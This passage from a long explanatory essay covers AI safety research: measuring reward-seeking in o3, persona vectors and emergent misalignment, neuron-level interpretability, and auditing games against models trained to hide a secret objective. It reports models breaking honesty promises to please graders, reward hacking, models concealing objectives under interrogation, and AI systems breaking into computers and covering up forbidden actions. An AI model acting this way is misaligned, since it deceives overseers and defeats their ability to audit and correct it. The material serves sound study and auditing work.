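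*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for it in another OpenAI model, o3. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed that belief and checked whether the model's behaviour changed with it.

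They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers describing what the grader preferred, because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise it as a test. When they gave GPT-5.5 a conflict between grader and users, it identified the set-up as a test and sided with the users. Training on the invented documents also failed at first. A model that learned that one party liked a certain style of code often inferred that the others liked it as well, so following the grader could also have been an attempt to please users.

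Their solution was to train two copies of the model on opposite conflicts. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, while the other learned the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. If $R_1$ is the share of programs with mostly double marks from the first copy and $R_2$ the share from the second, the measure is

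$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model favors the grader. The logarithms keep the measure from shrinking when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. To check the method, the researchers built three model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault. One was trained to please the grader, another to please users, and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

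The researchers then applied it to snapshots saved at different points in o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, the measure changed little.

In another test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete its task by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

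| Snapshot of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Gap $\Delta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any invented documents. It became honest most of the time after learning that the grader wanted honesty, but changed little after learning that the company's leadership did. At the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. The evidence for a change during training is therefore the widening gap, and the 40% and 87% alone would be misleading.

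Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a version trained in reward hacking, which means cheating on tests to get a higher score. Changing what the grader supposedly wanted shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the reward-hacking version's by 86.

These results are worrying but narrow. The o3 snapshots came from one training run, and OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it. The tests covered programming, where models get especially heavy reinforcement learning, and the upward trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The researchers also can't rule out that some difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the same method found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before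 and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. That was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little of the relevant training, but the result does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training is. Over 1,000 rounds of a single kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the same 1,000 rounds cover 100 kinds of task, each such trick gets about ten chances, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* explored this idea in a mathematical toy model. Reward-seeking came to dominate when the training was varied enough, and the rarer it was at the start, the more variety this took. If real training works the same way, the variety that developers often add to remove a model's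 narrow bad habits could also encourage reward-seeking.

In December 2026, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, turned such arguments into a general method of measurement. It introduced a framework that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they verified it on several training set-ups and models. Users must first choose a trait and measure how often it appears, which OpenAI had not done for sycophancy before the April release.

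### Looking for a change of character inside the model

A white-box method might reveal a change of character before it is obvious in a model's answers. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes one for traits such as sycophancy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A program uses the description to produce answers with and without the trait, records the model's activations for both, and subtracts one average from the other:

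$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Suppose a model has only two neurons, whose activations average (3, 1) during flattering answers and (1, 1) during plain ones. The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0). If an update moves the model's usual activations from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.4), the first number has moved a quarter of the way from plain to flattering. The change in the second number is irrelevant to this trait. A real model has thousands of numbers at each layer, but the calculation is the same. Engineers can also strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting one.

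Anthropic's researchers tried this on two small open models, using training examples meant to produce evil, sycophantic or fabricated answers. The shift along each vector during training correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the finished model showed. The researchers could also spot many of the troublesome examples before training on them. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, compares a persona vector to a dial, because it gives some control over a trait but doesn't explain everything the model represents about that trait.

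OpenAI's work began with a stranger failure. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them to the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised violence or wrote that AI should enslave people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on security. The model had apparently learned how to write bad code and also something about the kind of character who would do so secretly.

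*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for that character in the activations. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, and checked which features became stronger after the bad training. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", stood out. Strengthening it made an aligned model misbehave, and weakening it improved a misaligned model's behavior. In some training runs, the feature revealed a problem before the model's sampled answers did. A little further training on harmless examples, even on unrelated subjects, could reverse the misalignment.

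Later research suggests where this persona comes from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open models, and weakened features tied to safety and to being an assistant. When they strengthened individual features in healthy models, up to 62% of the answers were misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the relevant patterns before any misaligned training. If this holds more widely, developers could build a monitor in advance instead of building it from a model that has already gone wrong.

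OpenAI could not have used these published methods in April 2025, because they appeared in the following months. A persona vector for sycophancy would probably have detected the change in GPT-4o, although Anthropic tested small models trained on fixed examples, not a large one trained on a mixture of rewards. But someone would first have had to decide to look for sycophancy, and they could then have found it with a simple black-box test, such as asking the old and new models for opinions on a hundred bad business plans and comparing how often each gave praise. Managers might have taken a measurement from inside the model more seriously than a tester's feeling that something was off. They would also have had to interpret it carefully, since the update was meant to improve the model's personality, and earlier work on activations had found persona and style hard to separate.

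The toxic persona feature might have missed the fault altogether, because flattering users is not villainous. The method that found this feature, which compares all the features before and after training, is more promising for faults that nobody has listed. But the April update altered several things at once, so many features would have changed for harmless reasons. Someone would still have had to recognise flattery among those changes and persuade the company to delay a model that its users liked.

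## Reading the neurons of a language model

A persona vector measures one trait that somebody has already named. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability aim more broadly to take a whole network apart and explain how its parts produce its behaviour. Neurons are the natural parts to start with, but for years most of the field thought they were too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, someone who had helped establish that view argued that it was mistaken.

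### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Researchers at OpenAI studied its neurons by finding the pictures that made each one respond most strongly. Many clearly detected a particular feature, such as a curve at a certain angle. But *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, also describes a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. When it fires, they can't tell from that neuron alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

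The same article described a circuit, a group of connected neurons that do a job together. One neuron detected cars by combining signals from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that the network had more things to represent than neurons, so training had stored cars across the dog neurons, where the two would rarely interfere.

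### Three features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to draw. They treated each feature as a direction in the space of activations. With two neurons, that space is a flat sheet, with one neuron's activation along each axis. Two features can lie along the two axes without affecting each other. To fit in a third, training can place all three directions 120 degrees apart:

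$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for feature 1 is then 1, and the readings for the other two are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. These false readings, called interference, do no harm here because a common type of neuron turns negative numbers into zero.

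| Features present | Activations | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features occur together, each reading is half what it should be. When all three occur together, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely coincide. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 1% of the cases where any is present. The toy networks learned overlapping arrangements when features were rare, but represented only the most important features when features were common.

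In a larger network with 1,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically interfere by only about 0.03, so the network could store many more than 1,000 features. Each neuron would then take part in many features, so its activation alone would reveal little.

Having more features than neurons, known as superposition, makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, for this distinction. Suppose two neurons represent two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate them. The cat-and-car neuron was therefore weaker evidence for superposition than many researchers took it to be.

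### Training a second network to separate the features

If features do overlap, a sparse autoencoder may be able to separate them. Engineers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations $x$ at one layer. The autoencoder converts each $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $a_i$, none of them negative. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

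$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the features in use. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy $x$ by mixing hundreds of meaningless entries. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Engineers also fix the length of each direction, since the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions.

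The penalty also distorts the result. Suppose the autoencoder has found the three directions in the triangle and describes the activations (1, 0) using only feature 1, at strength $a$. The total is then $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, this is smallest when $a$ is 0.9, although the true strength is 1. A feature with a true strength below 0.1 is set to zero. Later designs reduce this problem, for example by allowing a fixed number of active features instead of penalising their strength. The engineers still have to choose the dictionary's size, which affects what they find. A small dictionary might have one entry for all cars, and a larger one might have an entry for each make.

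In 2023, Anthropic researchers graded how well they could interpret the neurons and features of a small language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the grader couldn't suggest any function for it, while the median feature scored 12. A year later, they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held its activation at ten times the usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected its output.

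### Tracing one answer through a model

A dictionary of features doesn't show how the features work together. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches a particular answer. They first replace the model's neurons with a network, related to the sparse autoencoder, that predicts the neurons' output using only a few features at a time. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 2. They draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, remove the weakest, and group similar features by hand.

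In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. Both paths led to features for answering "Austin". A weaker arrow ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used some memorised association as well.

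A graph like this is only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by changing the model's activations. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step helped produce the original answer.

The method has serious limits. The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers had to add error terms for everything the substitute got wrong. The graph also doesn't show how the model's attention mechanism chooses which earlier words to draw on. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each prompt needed its own graph, which took a person several hours to understand even when the prompt was only a few dozen words long.

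### Simpler methods that did better

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations can look accurate and still lose much of the information the model uses. Lucius Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing one layer's activations with such a reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

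In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared features from the autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe did better, particularly on kinds of request missing from the training examples, and took far fewer resources to build. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

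Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple methods on AxBench, a set of tests that measure how well methods find and control concepts in language models. *Methodological disaster zone*, published by Stanford, mentions this result and argues more broadly that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple data analysis.

In all these comparisons, researchers could name the target beforehand. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the fault, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal something nobody was looking for, as it did with OpenAI's toxic persona feature. The results are therefore a stronger argument against using sparse autoencoders to detect known faults than against using them to find unknown ones.

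In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced a wider change of aims in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Over the previous year, the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers would start by choosing a safety problem that suited their skills, then measure whether their work helped. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers had found activations connected with recognising a test and suppressed them to see whether the model would behave worse, which they could do without understanding the rest of the model.

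The DeepMind team judges its progress with proxy tasks on current models. This protects researchers from spending years on a method that never helps anyone. But any proxy can fail to measure progress toward the real goal, and a method that would become useful only after many years of work might look like a failure on every task.

### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata had meanwhile joined Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that researchers, including himself, misread the original evidence for superposition. He now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The car signal in the dog neurons would count as storage only if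 a later neuron read it back out, and Cammarata reports that none does. That circuit is the only example he knows of.

Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. He kept the network's size and training data the same but made design changes that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

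He then varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range. The neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to all cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, each neuron in a smaller network should instead have combined more unrelated things.

This experiment is the strongest part of his case, because the neurons became readable while the amount of room and the data stayed the same. It applies less clearly to language models, which have to represent far more than a thousand categories of photograph. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from another image model, AlexNet, whose neurons gave people less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations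 vary most. But AlexNet dates from 2012, before the design changes that Cammarata credits, so both findings could be right.

For language models, Cammarata relies mostly on audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, which may do different jobs, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of an earlier model's neurons interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

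Part of the difference comes from how researchers decide that two things are related. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. He calls this spread from one pattern to a related one recursive generalization, and thinks it explains most neurons that still look polysemantic.

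Such explanations can be too easy to find, because someone looking for a link between two things can usually think of one. The history of a neuron's growth is better evidence than a link someone suggests afterwards, but that history is available for few neurons. Cammarata himself warns that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds and that readers shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

### Testing the labels

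A better check is whether a label predicts what the neuron does next. Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few experts.

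AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is unlikely to be about the same subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values the model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

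Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons matter at once. In the active experts, they kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that increase would lower the probability it typically gives the correct token from 13.5% to about 12.8%.

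Even a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training. An early OpenAI study found that loss falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05. By that rule, training with a little over half the computing power would raise loss by roughly 2.9%. The comparison is rough because newer models follow somewhat different curves. Still, the drop in performance is much smaller than Bushnaq estimated for sparse autoencoders, even though Tigges and colleagues removed activations throughout the model and he considered only a single layer.

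The companion paper is more cautious than the essay. It accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic and that its descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly. Its main claim is that a neuron's important activations have a few functions, which a short description can cover.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret neurons by what they contribute to the output. One neuron in an open Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. The researchers read these contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In about 1%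 or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour through its neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and neurons also helped an auditor find faults that researchers had planted. Neurons require no extra training or labelled examples, but a trained classifier is still usually better at detecting a known fault, as it was in DeepMind's comparison.

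### What the two sides are arguing about

One researcher called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports all these reactions, along with Cammarata's reply that some people had taken his claims too far and that he had not announced a full solution.

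The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. A company that sells interpretability tools has a financial interest in people believing that models are readable, which is a reason to want outside checks. Goodfire has made these easier by studying open models and publishing an atlas of their neurons.

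The 90% and 0.01% figures can both be right because they describe different things. Cammarata's figure is about whether people can label a network's parts. Hilton's is about how much of the network's working they understand, for which there is no agreed measure. People could label every part and still be unable to follow how the parts produce an answer. They could also understand how the network produces many of its answers without being able to rule out that it will do something dangerous.

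There is now fairly good evidence that people can label the parts, at least for strong activations in open models. Potts could fairly call the essay a hunch in October, but the companion paper in November included tests that the descriptions could have failed. He is still right that labels don't solve the underlying problems. Similarly, a complete wiring diagram hasn't explained the worm with 302 neurons.

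### Following a whole computation

Readable neurons would make an answer simpler to trace, because researchers could draw the graph from the model's own parts instead of a substitute model's. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than explanations built from sparse autoencoder features. They also repeated Anthropic's test with questions about cities, states and capitals. They found small groups of neurons that handled the step from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

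But a short question about Texas is a favourable case. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an anonymous paper, measured how many neurons a model needs for ordinary text. It used the 2.9% rise in loss from the Goodfire paper as its limit and tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest had about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed far more of them for each token.

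| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token, smallest to largest model | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person who spent one minute on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than two working years for a single token. AI agents could read the labels much faster, and the same labels would work for other tokens. Explaining what so many neurons do together is harder, because they affect one another from layer to layer and most of their individual contributions are small. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

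The 23-model study didn't cover what the neurons do, so it doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job. Inneratom-ai plan to test that claim separately. But they question how far Goodfire's sparsity figure applies. Tigges and colleagues didn't count one expert, which handles every token. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

Inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. If an expert receives mostly computer code, each of its neurons will seem to specialise in code. The researchers haven't yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, and its router sorts tokens differently, so the result may not apply there.

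Neurons are also only part of a language model. In the Dallas example, attention had to carry information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. An account that covers only neurons would not explain that step.

### Ruling out a dangerous behaviour

The most valuable result for safety would be to establish that a model won't do something harmful, such as sabotage a computer system after a particular date. Black-box tests can't establish this, but someone who understood the model's whole mechanism could in principle predict what it would do with untested inputs.

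The current evidence is far from that. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles in total. If 2% to 4% of the poles are not yet understood, 65,000 to 130,000 remain unexplained. An inspector who wants to rule something out has to account for these too, and can't assume they are as harmless as the rest.

Even complete labels might not reveal a danger that comes from how neurons are connected. Suppose a model inserts a security hole whenever it writes login code for one particular company. One neuron might respond to the company's name, another to login pages and a third to insecure code. The labels would all be correct, and none would look suspicious, since a model needs to recognise insecure code to warn people about it.

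Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a hidden fault affects one token in a million, removing the neurons responsible could raise the loss on that token by 10 but the average by only 0.00001. That is far below the rise of 0.058 that the 2.9% limit allows in a model with a loss of 2. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues set to zero could therefore include some that matter a lot in unusual situations.

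*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should be tested on situations unlike those that produced it, including patterns the model has never seen, gibberish, and prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Models are most likely to misbehave on these inputs, and an explanation's success on ordinary text is weak evidence that it will hold on them. Goodfire could run such tests on the same open models, and good results would strengthen its case considerably.

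White-box methods are better at showing that a danger is present than at showing that it is absent. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Evidence from the neurons helped them show that most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. The models did badly when asked about the subject, so questions alone would have suggested that the training had worked. An inspector can act on this kind of finding without understanding the rest of the model, but finding nothing would not have proved that the knowledge was gone.

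### Anthropic changes its aims

Anthropic's interpretability team had done more than any other to promote the full reverse engineering of language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the team said its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. It now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying how models reason at different levels of detail. The change began well before October, so it was not a response to Cammarata's essay.

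Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than any failure of the old methods. Inspectors have relied heavily on what models write, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants to develop monitors that read a model's activations while it works. Anthropic has also built natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into ordinary sentences.

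The other pressure came from real incidents. Claude and other AI models have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators need to find out what the model represented about its situation, for example whether it represented the computers as real. Lindsey points out that these are natural questions for interpretability. Answering them is also a much narrower task than explaining a whole network, and investigators can begin with a known event and work backwards, as the regulators did after the Flash Crash.

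## Models with a secret objective, built to test the auditors

An investigator of a known incident can check whether an explanation fits what happened, but an auditor who examines a model before its release has no incident to check against. If the audit finds nothing, the model may have no serious fault, or the auditor may have missed one. To measure how much auditors miss, researchers run auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret fault and other people or programs try to find it. The faulty model is a model organism, like the ones that Højmark and colleagues built to check their measure of reward-seeking.

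### Fifty-two flaws in a grader

Anthropic published the best-known of these games in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the company wanted to prepare before models developed hidden objectives on their own.

The planted fault resembles the one behind ChatGPT's flattery. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns which answers people prefer and then grades answers in their place. A reward model only approximates these preferences, and it makes systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would exploit these mistakes regardless of what the user needed, and would not reveal that it was doing so.

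Their recipe is easiest to follow in Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which repeated it with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed mistakes. According to these documents, reward models like chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations at the end of an answer. The researchers then had the model write several answers to each question and scored them by how many of the mistakes they exploited. Using pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, they trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. (The original team had used example answers and reinforcement learning for this step.)

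The researchers left five mistakes out of the second step by removing every example to which they applied. The model still learned to exploit these five, although only the documents had described them. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of habits, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a model with an objective of its own.

At this stage, the model still revealed its secret objective when questioned. When a user asked why it had also written a percentage as odds, it answered that reward models favour this. So the researchers had Claude interrogate it in many different ways, collected answers that revealed the secret and answers that kept it, and trained the model to prefer the second kind. When asked the same question again, the model replied that it found the format helpful. After this training it almost never revealed the secret, even when the interrogator already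 knew it.

### Why one team failed

In the original game, three of four teams found the objective. According to *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by Maxim AI, which sells software for testing AI, those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to trick the model into revealing its objective, and searched the training data. All three succeeded by finding the documents about reward models.

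The documents probably mattered so much because the fault was hard to recognize from conversation alone. Anyone chatting with the model might notice chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, or a pointless decimal place. But these look like unrelated quirks, and the model denied that they had a common cause. An auditor with the training data could search it for "chocolate" and find an article that explained the chocolate and listed other habits to check.

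A team without the data could still have tried to get the model to write as someone other than an assistant. An auditor can give it an unfinished passage about an assistant that behaves strangely, ending with "The root cause of these behaviors is that", and let it continue. Marks and colleagues found that 11.4% of such continuations revealed something about the reward-model mistakes. At that rate, 20 attempts have about a 91% chance of producing at least one clue. The auditor must control the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The method also depends on how thoroughly the model has learned to hide its objective. In the replication, it worked before the concealment training and almost never afterwards.

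Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then looked inside their model with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One feature became active when the model added a needless decimal, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also when it read the documents about reward models, so it connected habits that looked unrelated from outside. In the ordinary model, though, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual label. The researchers already knew the secret objective when they found the feature, and they aren't sure that it would have helped a team that didn't.

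One team losing once is weak evidence about what access auditors need. The game was also easier for the teams with the data than a real audit would be, because when a model picks up a fault by accident, the data doesn't usually include documents that explain it.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the secret. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave the same model to an AI auditor, which can start over as many times as needed. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early guess, so the researchers ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and reading the model's internals again mattered most. But the researchers had used this game while developing the auditor, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

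### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Testing an auditing method on only one faulty model can't show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, one for each combination of 14 faults, two ways of planting them, and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. The faults include a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, invented citations on AI safety, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each fault with either conversations that showed it or documents that described it. The milder training against confession used only good examples of concealment, while the tougher training also penalised confessions.

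The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model working as an agent. It could always chat with the suspect model and change that model's standing instructions. The researchers then gave it one additional tool at a time. At the end of each audit, it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, an easier standard than a real audit would use. It made 16 attempts for each model in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

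| Tool added to ordinary chat | Faults found |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
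| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

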